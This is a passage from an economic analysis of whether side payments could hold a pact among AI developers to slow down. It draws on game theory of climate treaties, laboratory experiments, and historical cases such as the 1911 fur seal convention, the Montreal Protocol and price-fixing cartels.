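The scheme works more easily if outsiders lose as the pact grows, as they might if members shared their research only with one another. In an earlier working paper with the same title as his article, Weikard (2005) found that the full pact is then the only stable one. Eyckmans and Finus reach the same conclusion when growth never lowers the members' total, since every outsider then has a reason to join. Members of a safety pact might create these conditions by sharing models or compute only among themselves, but this would have to hurt outsiders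 more than they gain in customers and safety from the members' restraint.

### Why identical firms have nothing to trade

Payments made no difference for the identical pair in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the same holds for any number of identical members. Either all of them want to stay in the pact or all want to leave, and if all want to leave, none gains enough from it to pay the others to stay.

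*Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* (Colmer, 2011) gives an example in which seven identical countries can cut pollution. Each unit cut is worth 100 to every country, and a country that cuts q units bears a cost of 50q². A country acting only in its own interest cuts 1 unit. Members of a pact count the benefit to one another, so each member of a three-country pact cuts 3 units.

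In that pact the world cuts 13 units, and each member earns 1,300 − 450 = 850. If one member leaves, the other two cut back to 2 units each and the world cuts 9, so the leaver earns 900 − 50 = 850. The pact of three just holds, because a member earns the same by staying or leaving. In a pact of four, each member earns 1,100 and would earn 1,250 by leaving. Keeping all four would take another 600 in total, which payments among them cannot supply. The largest stable pact therefore has three members, and it achieves 24 per cent of the gain that cooperation among all seven would bring.

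Colmer then varied how much it costs each country to cut. Without payments, even the slightest difference in costs means that only pacts of two are stable. With the widest differences he tried, and still without payments, the only stable pact joins the two countries with the highest costs, which therefore cut the least. It achieves 2 per cent of the possible gain. With payments, the pact still has three members but achieves 46 per cent, because it can keep the countries that cut the most.

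In the same set-up, a member of a three-member pact that cuts more than the group's average would rather leave, and one that cuts less would rather stay, so those that cut less pay those that cut more. It seems reasonable to expect the same among AI developers if a pact required the largest slowdown from the firms that could slow down most cheaply. This is an inference, since Eyckmans and Finus knew of no work on unequal players outside environmental agreements when they wrote, and AI developers impose risks on one another in ways that a linear benefit from cuts does not capture.

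Differences between countries do not always help cooperation. According to Sartzetakis's (2018) review of the climate literature, Barrett found in 1997 that differences hardly affect the size of stable pacts, whereas McGinty found that they can enlarge pacts once countries can pay each other by trading permits. According to the same review, Fuentes-Albero and Rubio found in 2010 that differences do not improve cooperation without transfers, but that with transfers, cooperation increases as countries differ more in how much they suffer from pollution. Weikard is more hopeful, finding that under his rule large pacts among unequal players "may well be stable."

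A larger pact is not always more useful. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, studied two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other. Payments enlarged the pact only by drawing in the less sensitive type, and total emissions hardly fell. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, found that large pacts can hold without payments, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

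Paying more developers to join could likewise make a pact look impressive but change very little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only developers at the frontier create risk, so paying a company far behind achieves nothing unless it could catch up. But indifference to catastrophe is a bigger worry in AI than in climate, because a single indifferent developer might cause one. A large payment to keep that developer in the pact could be worthwhile, and it would have to be large, because the developer would not count the reduced safety as a loss if it left.

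### Other ways to divide the money

Developers negotiating a pact would probably first consider a simple rule, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to size. Economists would suggest the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory that gives each member its average contribution to the total over every order in which the members could have joined. They might also suggest Nash bargaining, which gives each firm what it would earn if everybody raced, plus a share of the gain from the pact.

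The table applies these rules to the original example, where the pact has a surplus of 5 and the three firms divide 180. "Size" is what each firm earns when all three race.

| Rule | Leader | Middle firm | Laggard | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 110 | 50 | 15 | |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | Leader |
| In proportion to size | 115.7 | 51.4 | 12.9 | Laggard |
| Shapley value | 105 | 55 | 20 | Leader |
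| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 103.3 | 53.3 | 23.3 | Leader |
| Outside option plus equal share of surplus | 111.67 | 51.67 | 16.67 | Nobody |

Equal shares ignore the differences between the firms. Shares by size keep the leader in the pact but underpay the laggard, because a small firm that free rides can do well for its size. The Shapley value comes closer because it counts what each firm earns alone and what it adds to each possible pact, but it leaves out what a firm earns by staying outside while the others cooperate. If that amount rises from 15 to 30 for the laggard, its Shapley share stays at 20, although it would now leave. Nash bargaining compares the pact with a race among all three firms, but a firm thinking of leaving expects the other two to keep cooperating without it.

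In Eyckmans and Finus' example, the best pact that any division of the gains can hold together has three members, a, b and c. Under the Shapley value, member a gets 2.3 but could earn 3.3 by leaving, while member c gets 3.3 but could earn only 1 by leaving. The pact therefore breaks up, as it does under all the conventional rules they tried. Their own scheme holds it together, and the four players then earn 75.5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield, compared with at most 45.3 per cent under the conventional rules.

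Colmer compares sharing rules among five unequal countries. No pact was stable under the Shapley value. Nash bargaining achieved 30 per cent of the possible gain with equal weights and 49 per cent when each country was weighted by its damage from pollution. Paying each member its outside option first achieved 76 per cent, with four of the five countries in the pact. These figures are weak evidence of how often the other rules fail, because Colmer searched through simulated parameters for a case in which the Shapley value fails. But Weikard proved that paying outside options first stabilises every pact that any sharing rule could, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of example.

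Full cooperation was still not possible in either example. Payments between members only redistribute money. Eyckmans and Finus report that the largest stable pacts in their climate model with Carraro included four of the six world regions.

Some versions of the Shapley value account for effects on outsiders, including one by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2004). Colmer objects that such rules assume either that all players are alike or that everyone cooperates, and a pact that includes everyone usually fails when free riding is strong.

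The simple rules have the advantage that anyone can apply them. Equal shares require only the total, and shares by size require revenue or spending figures, which auditors could check. Paying each firm its outside option requires knowing what it would have earned outside the pact, which no one can observe.

### The numbers nobody has

Climate economists can at least estimate how much each region would lose from warming and pay to cut emissions. An AI developer's payoff inside the pact depends on how long the restraint lasts and how many customers it loses in the meantime. Its payoff outside the pact depends on how great the danger is, what the other members would do, and how valuable it is to be first. No company publishes these figures, and most have probably not worked them out.

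Small errors matter because the surplus is the difference between two large totals. In the pair with unequal gains from progress, the surplus was 1.0 when the hazard was 4 per cent a year. At 3.5 per cent, racing becomes more attractive to both firms. Their outside options total 27.15, against 26.39 for pacing, so the surplus becomes a shortfall of about 0.8. Nobody can estimate the hazard precisely enough to tell 4 per cent from 3.5, and data could not settle even a disagreement between one expert who put it at 1 per cent and another who put it at 10.

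The prize for winning makes the payments even harder to set. Suppose winning the race is worth $1 trillion to a developer, and leaving the pact raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Its outside option is then worth $10 billion more, which equals the leader's entire gap in the example. A developer that estimated the increase at five points would ask for $50 billion, and no audit could prove the estimate wrong.

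Firms also have a reason to exaggerate, because the scheme pays them according to what they say they could earn elsewhere. In the three-firm pact, suppose the leader claims an outside option of 114 instead of 110, and the others each add 1 to theirs. The claims then add up to 181 against a total of 180, so the pact looks unaffordable even though it has a true surplus of 5. Auditors could check some of the evidence behind these claims, such as current revenue and contracts for computing power, but not how much a company expects to earn in the future.

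Honest optimism causes the same problem. If three developers each believe they have an even chance of winning a race without a pact, their estimates add up to 150%. Each would demand half the prize to stay in the pact, so together they would demand more than the whole prize.

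## Do payments still work when firms can leave, hold out or bargain again?

The sharing scheme assumes that the remaining members carry on when one firm leaves, that the firms negotiate only once, that nobody gains by joining late, and that firms use payments only to hold the pact together. Each assumption can fail, and some of these failures reduce the need for payments.

### What the others do after an exit

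In the three-firm pact, the leader earns 100 inside and 110 outside, so the other two must pay it at least 10 to stay. But it earns 110 outside only because they keep holding back after it leaves. If its exit restarted the race, it would earn 90 on the earlier figures, and perhaps less, because firms that have just seen a pact fail may trust one another less. Suppose the race after a failed pact yields 80, 35 and 5. The outside options then add up to 120 instead of 175, and the surplus rises from 5 to 60. Each firm also earns more in the pact than it would by leaving, so no side payments are needed.

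Climate economists disagree about what the other countries do when one leaves an agreement. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assume that they stop cooperating too. *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 2005) compares the payments that follow from each view. Chander and Tulkens's formula gives every country what it would earn without any cooperation, plus a share of the total gain. If each country's share matches its share of the marginal damage from warming, no group of countries can do better by forming a smaller agreement. With equal shares, the formula gives the Nash bargaining division, which the leader rejected in the earlier comparison because it expected the others to keep cooperating.

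Payments can help or do harm, depending on the assumption chosen. Eyckmans and Tulkens simulated a Kyoto-style pact between Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union. Without payments, the former Soviet Union would gain by leaving if the other two carried on with the pact. Chander and Tulkens's payments remove that gain, but cost Japan so much that it would do better outside. All three stay in if the payments first give each member what it would get by leaving.

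It therefore seems safer to assume that the others will carry on. If that is wrong, some members will have received money they did not need, but wrongly assuming that the others will stop can drive out a member that pays. The cautious assumption may also rule out a pact that would have held. In the same simulations this loss was small, since payments based on the cautious assumption could sustain a four-region pact with 94.5 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

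The earlier table of two-firm pacts suggests that if one firm left, the remaining two would not go back to racing, because they would earn more by keeping their pact. If the leader left, the middle firm and the laggard would together earn 55 by keeping their pact, compared with 50 in an ordinary race and 40 in the worse one. If the laggard left, the leader and the middle firm would together lose at least 15 by racing, and if the middle firm left, the other two would lose at least 5. A firm thinking of leaving can work this out too, so the threat of a race may not deter it. Finus adds that if everyone believed in such a severe punishment, full cooperation would hold whenever the payments were right, so the theory does little to explain why countries so often fail to cooperate.

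According to Eyckmans and Tulkens, Chander replies that farsighted countries would leave a pact that had lost a member, because they look beyond the immediate loss. They might expect the collapse to bring the leaver back to negotiate. If the example's figures are yearly, the middle firm and the laggard together earn about 68 in the full pact after paying the leader, and 55 without the leader. Restoring the pact is therefore worth about 13 a year to them. A year of racing would cost them between 5 and 15, which they would recover within fourteen months of restoring the pact. But a year of racing on AI may produce systems that nobody can uninvent, and a disaster would make the pact impossible to restore.

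A threat to quit the pact if another firm leaves can be more believable in AI than in a climate treaty. When a country leaves a climate treaty, every tonne that the others cut still reduces warming. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing, risk depends only on the most advanced firm. If that firm leaves and races, the others' restraint no longer makes anyone safer and only loses them customers, so they may race in their own interest. If a lagging firm leaves, the frontier does not move until that firm catches up, so the others do better to stay in the pact for the time being. This is an inference from a two-firm model, and the last row of the table applies it to the example.

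| After an exit, the others | Leader's outside option | Middle firm's | Laggard's | Surplus | Smallest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on holding back | 110 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 10, to the leader |
| Race | 80 | 35 | 5 | 60 | None |
| Race only if the leader left | 80 | 50 | 15 | 35 | None |

On this view, the pact can keep the leader without paying it. But the threat works only on a leader that fears a race. A leader that expects to win outright may value the race at 110 or more, and would then want as much money as before to stay. A pact that depends on the threat is also fragile, because a false report that the leader has cheated could start the race the members signed the pact to avoid.

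Both stability tests consider only one developer leaving at a time, but two could leave together. In the example, no pair would gain by doing so. The leader and the middle firm would together earn 145 if they left, compared with about 163 in the full pact after payments. Firms with close commercial ties might do better as a pair than in this example.

### Bargaining again

Real agreements come up for renewal, so a firm that leaves now may face worse terms next time, and the members can use money from the next round to reward those who stayed. A rule that treats each round separately ignores both effects, which is why Weikard and Dellink find that it is no longer optimal when agreements are renewed.

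Suppose the laggard can earn 30 outside, so the full pact falls 10 short. The firms negotiate twice, with the same payoffs in each round and no discounting. The second round is the last, so the one-round rule applies there and the full pact fails again. Any two firms can still form a stable pact. Suppose all three expect the leader and the middle firm to form one, which would bring the three firms 175 in total.

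If a firm left in the first round, however, the others could push for whichever stable pact would be worst for it. If the laggard left, for instance, the others might offer it a pact with the middle firm that paid it 10, no more than it would earn in a race. The table shows what each firm could count on after leaving in the first round.

| Firm | First round, outside | Second round, at worst | Both rounds |
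|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Middle firm | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Laggard | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Together | 190 | 140 | 330 |

If all three stay in the first round, they earn 180 in that round and 175 in the next, or 355 in total. The full pact, which was 10 short in a single round, now has 25 to spare. The laggard will accept as little as 10 in the first round, because staying gets it 30 in the second round and leaving gets it only 10. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to return to racing, since each of the threatened pacts would hold by itself.

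Weikard and Dellink also divide the later pact's surplus among only the countries that belonged to both pacts, and give newcomers just their outside options. In their climate model of twelve regions over a century, the best stable pact without renegotiation has five members and achieves 46 per cent of the possible gain. With one renegotiation after thirty years, eleven regions join at first and the gain rises to 62 per cent. If the renegotiation comes after twenty years, all twelve join at first but the gain is 59 per cent, and if it comes after ninety years the gain is 47 per cent. Renegotiating earlier leaves more at stake in the second pact, which strengthens the threat of losing a share of its surplus, but it also ends the ambitious first pact sooner. In every case the second pact shrinks to the same five members.

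The threat of worse terms in the next round deters an AI developer from leaving only if it will still need a pact by then. A developer that expects to have an unbeatable lead within a year would not be deterred by a renewal three years away. If Amodei is right that six weeks is a substantial delay, a safety pact might need renewing every few months, although nobody has worked out the best interval.

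Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies bargaining without a timetable. Players can sign or cancel binding agreements in any period, and groups that already have an agreement can sign larger ones together. Cancelling an agreement also cancels every larger agreement built on it. Heitzig does not analyse the case where one member withdraws and the rest continue, so his results fit the assumption that an exit ends the pact.

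In this model, once the players reach an agreement that covers everybody, nobody ever cancels it, however much or little they care about the future. Reaching one is harder, because some players may prefer to form a smaller agreement first and negotiate from a stronger position. Patience can make this worse. A year of racing costs the three firms $40 billion together, so if they met every week, a week of delay would cost them about $0.8 billion. A better share of the full pact could be worth billions every year, so each firm could afford to wait a long time for it.

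Heitzig finds that much depends on whether members divide what an agreement adds to their payoffs in the current period or over the whole future, counting later periods for less. If they divide the long-run gains, and every agreement leaves its signatories together no worse off in the long run, then nobody ever gains by cancelling, and n players reach full agreement in at most n − 1 steps. This holds at any level of patience, and whether one member can cancel an agreement or all must consent. When members divide only current gains, are very patient and can each cancel alone, Heitzig can neither prove that they reach full agreement nor find a case where they fail. He thinks this combination is the most realistic for the carbon markets that motivate his model.

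A safety pact may not meet the condition on long-run gains, because so much of the benefit goes to outsiders. In Heitzig's benchmark, where everybody is about to join, very patient signatories must capture a share of the total gain roughly equal to their combined bargaining weight. The pact between the leader and the middle firm raises the industry's total earnings by 35, from 140 to 175, but its members' earnings rise by only 15. If all three firms had equal weights, the two members would need about 23. Three firms still reach full agreement in Heitzig's model by another route, in which they share current gains, but four or more would have no such assurance.

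The payments could also become very large. For a player that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a single week carries only about 1/520 of the weight in its long-run payoff, so the others would have to pay it about 520 in one week to raise that payoff by 1. Heitzig proves that, under long-run sharing, if players are nearly patient and any full agreement would last, they can go on forever without reaching a full agreement only if payments grow at a similar rate as the players become more patient. In a set of four-player examples where pairs kept forming and dissolving, the largest payment grew from 64 to about 30,000 as the players became more patient, though no long-run payoff exceeded 205. Heitzig has since tightened his definition of a worthwhile move, which rules out a cycle on a fixed schedule, so these figures only illustrate how payments could grow.

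Heitzig assumes that players can pay any amount, but developers that spend more than they earn cannot. A cap on payments could prevent full agreement if a player would lose by joining and the others could not pay enough to cover its loss. A cap might also help, because players might be unable to afford the smaller deals that block full agreement. Heitzig cannot say which effect would be stronger.

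### Holding out, and entering to be paid

A firm that expects a pact to form may do best to join last. In Heitzig's example, four manufacturers can form a cartel. The least efficient one earns 2.28 if nobody cooperates and 4.31 if all four sign together. If the other three sign first, it earns 4.33 while it waits and 4.97 once it joins. It gains by waiting because it already benefits from the cartel's high prices when it joins, and the members then divide only what its joining adds. The full cartel still forms within two steps, but in a safety pact the firm that waits may be racing in the meantime.

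Waiting is even more attractive if the members pay outsiders for restraint. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, model countries that suffer some harm from staying out of a treaty, such as a loss of reputation. The members can pay each outsider just enough to cut its emissions without leaving it worse off. If the membership is fixed, the members benefit and the outsiders lose nothing. But the members share the bill, so a country that leaves stops paying and starts to receive money. The remaining members also buy smaller cuts after it leaves, which is a reason to stay, but in a large enough pact the incentive to avoid the bill is stronger.

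Colmer's seven identical countries could sustain a pact of three without payments. If the three members pay the four outsiders to cut 4 units each instead of 1, then by Hoel and Schneider's formulas each outsider needs 450, so each member pays 600 and ends up with 1,450. A member that left would earn 1,650, so with payments only a pact of two is stable.

The table compares this case with one where a country that stays out loses a further 400 in reputation. Full cooperation would cut 49 units.

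| Cost of staying out | Members, outsiders unpaid | Total cut | Members, outsiders paid | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| 400 | 5 | 27 | 3 | 25 |

In the first row, the payments shrink the pact, but the world still cuts emissions more because outsiders now make many of the cuts. In the second row, reputation was already sustaining a larger pact, and paying outsiders makes total cuts smaller. The one exception Hoel and Schneider identify is a pact that every country would have joined anyway, which survives because there are no outsiders to pay. They leave aside the risk that regular payments might make staying out more respectable and so reduce its reputational cost.

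This matters for AI developers too, since Amodei credits responsible practices with helping Anthropic recruit. If rivals were paid for restraint without joining the pact, staying out might look like a normal commercial choice, and firms that had joined for their reputation would have less reason to stay.

One reply is that members could commit themselves to stay. Petrakis and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, look for conditions under which a committed group of countries could use its own gains to pay less willing countries to join, and so bring emissions to the level that is best for the world. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that success is almost trivial once some countries cooperate regardless of their own incentives. Such a commitment is also inconsistent with a self-enforcing agreement. The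 same objection applies to AI developers, which have not yet shown that they can bind themselves.

A more practical reply is to pay only firms that join, and to pay late joiners no better than early ones. Weikard and Dellink's division does this by reserving the later surplus for the original members. The pact could also promise every member the best terms it ever gives anyone. Suppose the laggard waits and then asks for 2 more than the early members accepted. Having to match that for every member would raise the cost of the concession from 2 to 6, more than the pact's whole surplus of 5, so the members could credibly refuse. A closing date alone would be weaker, because the members would still gain by paying a firm to join after it had passed.

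Payments might also attract firms that would not otherwise exist. Hoel and Schneider treat the number of countries as fixed, which is reasonable for countries but not for companies. Suppose a new company could buy computing power and hire researchers for 2, then collect 3 for agreeing not to use them. Paying one such entrant would use up 3 of the three-firm pact's surplus of 5, and paying a second would leave the pact 1 short. Researchers at a member firm could do the same by resigning to start a company.

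Catching up with the frontier costs far more than registering a company, which limits the problem. But restraint makes catching up cheaper, because the frontier moves more slowly and the members may leave some customers unserved. The longer a pact lasted, the more firms might be able to threaten it. The members could pay only developers that existed by a certain date, which would remove the incentive to enter just to be paid. To restrain new firms that entered to compete, they would still need a law or control over something every entrant must buy.

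### Offers that make things worse

Two firms that know everything about each other and can sign any contract without cost may still fail to reach the outcome that is best for them together. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players make binding offers before a game begins to pay one another depending on what they do in it, and find that these offers do not always lead to an efficient outcome.

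In an invented example, firms A and B each earn 10 if both pace and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. Each firm could promise to pay the other 7 for pacing. If B paces, A would then get 16 from racing and 17 from pacing, before paying B the 7 it owes either way. The same holds for B, so both would pace, the two payments would cancel out, and each would end up with 10.

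But A can do better by changing its offer. It promises B 5 if B paces while A races, and 20 if A paces. A makes the second promise to rule out its own pacing, which would now leave it with a loss, so B knows that A will race. B earns 6 if it races too and 7 if it paces (2 plus the payment of 5), so it paces. A ends up with 11 instead of 10, while the two firms' total falls from 20 to 18.

However the firms divide the 20 they earn by pacing together, at least one gets 10 or less and has a reason to make this kind of offer. The result resembles the deal in which one firm pays its rival to stop and races on alone, but here the firms end up with it even though joint pacing would earn them more in total.

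The failure depends on how the firms make their offers. In the example, A acts alone and B cannot refuse the promise of 20. Without that promise, A would rather pace and collect B's 7. A single contract that takes effect only when everybody has signed would leave less room for such one-sided promises. The order of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain more efficient outcomes, of a certain type, when they take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time. A safety pact would therefore do well to set all payments in one agreement and forbid members from making private deals about speed.

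Binding offers can also be used to extract money. Suppose a seller owns a weapon and has two possible buyers, each of whom values it at 3 and would lose 10 if the other had it. The seller could sell it to one of them for 13, but could earn 20 by keeping it and charging each buyer 10 not to hand it to the other. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti showed in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that a seller can collect money even from buyers who do not get the object, and may do best by selling to nobody when the harm is large compared with the object's value.

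An AI developer could try something similar by threatening to publish a dangerous model or license it to the most reckless firm in the industry. It could also threaten to leave the pact. In the original three-firm example, the laggard earns 20 inside and 15 outside, so it would stay without being paid. But if it left, the other two might earn 145 instead of 160, so they would rather pay it anything up to 15 than see it leave. The sharing scheme pays a firm for what it would gain by leaving, but a firm that makes threats can demand up to the harm its exit would do to the others.

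The laggard would lose 5 by carrying out its threat to leave, so the others might not believe it and refuse to pay. It could make the threat more credible by signing a contract with an outsider under which it forfeits 20 if it stays in the pact unpaid. Binding contracts thus help firms carry out threats as much as they help them keep promises. The members could limit such threats by requiring one another to disclose outside contracts, and by paying a firm only for income it loses through restraint, under a formula fixed in advance.

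Such a rule is easy to keep when the threat is a loss of 15, but much harder when a developer can credibly threaten a catastrophe. In that case the members would rather pay than keep the rule, and the developer knows this.

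## Has paying for restraint worked in experiments and in history?

No group of governments or firms is known to have divided money by first paying each member what it would get outside the group. The closest tests are simulations that use estimates for real regions of the world to check which climate treaties would hold.

### Payments in climate simulations

Eyckmans and Finus (2004), in *An Empirical Assessment of Measures to Enhance the Success of Global Climate Treaties*, divided the world into six regions. If all six cooperated, the average cut in emissions would rise from about 4 per cent to 37 per cent, and the world would gain about $1.8 trillion in consumption, with future years discounted. China and the "rest of the world" region would make the largest cuts, 68 and 56 per cent, because cuts are cheapest there. But compared with no agreement, China would lose $284 billion and the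 "rest of the world" region $52 billion, while the European Union would gain $924 billion and the United States $637 billion.

Payments among the members can keep at most four of these six regions in the agreement, but adding outside money might get almost every country to sign.

Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010), in *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, updated the model and examined every possible pact among its six regions. Without payments, only a pact between the United States and the European Union passed both stability tests. With payments, every pact of two or three regions could keep its members, but the pact of all six could not.

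In this climate model, payments could hold together one five-region pact that left out the European Union, although the European Union would suffer heavily from warming. A pact in the model aims for whatever is best for its members together, so admitting the European Union would mean deeper emissions cuts, which would cost every member more. Without it, the other five came close to the best total the world could reach. The developer most afraid of a disaster could likewise push an AI pact towards terms that would make the others leave. That developer might do better to accept weaker terms than it wants.

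If one departure ended all cooperation, as Chander and Tulkens assume, payments in the same model could keep all six regions cooperating. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union would pay about $590 billion to China and the rest of the world to secure a combined gain of about $1 trillion. The payments come to more than half the gain but less than 0.2 per cent of consumption in the model.

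All these results come from one model, but *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2014) compared five models. The table gives the share of the gain from full cooperation that the best pact achieved in each model. CWS is a version of the six-region model above.

| Model | Regions | Best stable pact, no payments | Best pact that payments can hold | Largest pact that payments can hold |
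|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 9% | 47% | 6 regions |
| STACO | 12 | 3% | 68% | 9 regions |
| CWS | 6 | 77% | 100% | 6 regions |
| WITCH | 13 | 5% | 38% | 4 regions |
| RICE | 6 | No stable pact | 11% | 2 regions |

The columns with payments count pacts that no member would leave, even if an outsider would like to join. For WITCH, the economists could examine only seven pacts. Their method also limited the search for the best payments in WITCH and RICE, so both models' figures are probably too low.

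Payments helped in every model, and Lessmann and colleagues call that result robust. How much they help is far less certain, since the best pact with payments secures about a tenth of the possible gain in RICE and all of it in CWS. Results also differ between versions of CWS, as payments could hold all six regions together in this version but not in Bréchet and colleagues' version. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, also found that payments could not hold a worldwide pact together, though they could hold smaller pacts that would still do a good deal for the climate.

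The models also differ on who needs to be paid. Without payments, a pact of the rich countries failed in all five, but the United States wanted to leave it in three models and to stay in the other two. The models give fairly similar estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, but differ much more on which regions warming would hurt most. AI developers have the same kind of disagreement about danger, and far less data to settle it.

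Payments based on fairness usually reduced the number of pacts that could keep their members. Lessmann and colleagues tested four common rules for sharing out emission permits, based on population, past emissions, historical responsibility and ability to pay. In the MICA model, 54 pacts could keep their members without payments, but only four to six could under each rule. The one clear exception was in the CWS model, where sharing permits by past emissions raised the number from 5 to 16. A formula that looks fair to outsiders could therefore break up a pact that would have held without payments.

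### Payments in the laboratory

In simulations, each region always takes the deal with the highest payoff, but people may refuse a deal they dislike or break one they have accepted. *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) tested an optimal sharing rule in the laboratory. This kind of experiment skips the hardest step, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows every player's outside option, while nobody knows an AI developer's.

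Other experiments test how people respond to the terms of a pact. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, people chose whether to join a pact to fund something that benefited everyone, including those who stayed out. As theory predicts, few joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the members as a group. Easier terms did not attract more members, although theory predicts that they would. Contributions rose substantially when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all. People seem to care about how a pact's terms are set as well as how much they must contribute. Developers that rejected a demanding plan written by a rival might accept a modest one that they had set together, although the least cautious developer would then determine how modest it was.

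Promises also need to be enforced. In another experiment, members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. The shared benefit shrank, partly because many members cheated. In theory, pacts should have been larger and the benefit greater, because a pact that must cover enforcement needs more members to be worthwhile. The benefit grew significantly when the pact could form only if everyone joined.

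Direct payments between two players have worked better. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) let each player promise, before the game, to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation roughly doubled, to about half of all choices. In *Endogenous transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007) also found much more cooperation when such payments were possible, and the most when both players offered the same amount.

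Equal payments cancel out if both players cooperate, but they still change the incentives, because a player who defects must pay the other and receives nothing back. These experiments let players pay only for cooperation, which ruled out the one-sided offers that Jackson and Wilkie warn about. The rules also enforced every payment, and the players saw each other's choices immediately and had only small sums at stake.

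### A share of the sealskins

Governments paid for restraint long before economists had a theory of it. By 1911 hunters had killed most of the fur seals that breed on the Pribilof Islands off Alaska. Hunting at sea was especially wasteful, because many of the seals that hunters shot sank, and many of the dead were mothers whose pups then starved. Hunters on the breeding beaches could pick out young males that the herd could spare. The United States and Russia owned the main breeding islands, while Canadian and Japanese ships did much of the hunting at sea.

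In the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on Canada's behalf) agreed to ban hunting at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands every year to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which owned a small breeding island, gave 10 per cent of its skins to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, to be recovered from later deliveries of skins. If the United States stopped the killing on land to let the herd recover, it owed Britain and Japan $10,000 a year each instead.

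Patrols could see a ship hunting, and officers of any member country could seize it. The yearly payments increased as the herd recovered, so Canada and Japan had a reason to want it to recover. A country that went back to hunting at sea would have given up its share.

The members also refused to import skins taken at sea, and legal skins had to carry official marks. These rules were partly a threat to the members' own hunters. They also discouraged newcomers, because a ship registered in a fifth country could hunt freely but would struggle to sell its catch. Without the rules, the payments might have attracted new hunters hoping for a share.

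The herd grew to more than a million, and the convention lasted 30 years. Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals were eating fish its fishermen wanted. The four countries, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, signed a similar agreement in 1957.

The countries that stopped hunting were paid in skins that their restraint produced. A safety pact would produce a lower chance of disaster, which developers can't divide and hand out as payment, so they would have to pay one another out of their ordinary income. Those countries were also giving up a declining business, whereas a developer that slows down gives up a share of a market growing extremely fast.

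### Money and trade bans in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which expected to make many refrigerators, stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

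Members of the Montreal Protocol refill its Multilateral Fund every three years, and the richer countries have put in more than $4 billion. The fund paid its larger grants in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production by 2010, and it released the money each year as inspectors confirmed the cuts. China therefore stood to lose the remaining payments if it stopped cutting, and the fund never had to pay the full sum in advance.

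The money came with a threat, since members had agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out lost more of its trade. The money and the threat applied to the same countries at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. China and India stayed out until they were offered money, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough for them.

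CFCs were also cheap to replace. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, and engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory, so the fund could work out how much to pay. An AI developer asked to hold back has no substitute to sell in the meantime. Its cost is whatever it might have earned by getting ahead, which inspectors can't estimate by examining its facilities.

The treaty's monitoring has been good but slow. Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the banned gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell, so detection seems to have worked, but only after about five years. The ozone layer could recover from a delay of that length,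 but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two fiercely competing developers could not keep a pact if cheating stayed hidden for even five months.

### How price-fixers compensated one another

Cartels are a closer comparison for AI developers than treaties are, because their members are competing companies with no government to enforce their bargains. From around 1990, Roche, BASF and a few other companies secretly divided the world market for several vitamins. Archer Daniels Midland and its rivals did the same for citric acid between 1991 and 1995. The companies' aim was to overcharge customers, and their payments to each other were part of the crime, but the cartels show that a few rivals can run a system of payments for years.

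Each company had a quota and regularly reported its sales. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy the product from one that had sold less. Suppose two companies each have a quota of 50 tonnes, the price is 10 a tonne and production costs 6 a tonne. If A sells 54 tonnes and B sells 46, A makes a profit of 216 and B makes 184. If A then has to buy its four extra tonnes from B at the full price, each company produces 50 tonnes and makes 200. A gains nothing from taking B's customers, so it has little reason to cut its price to win them.

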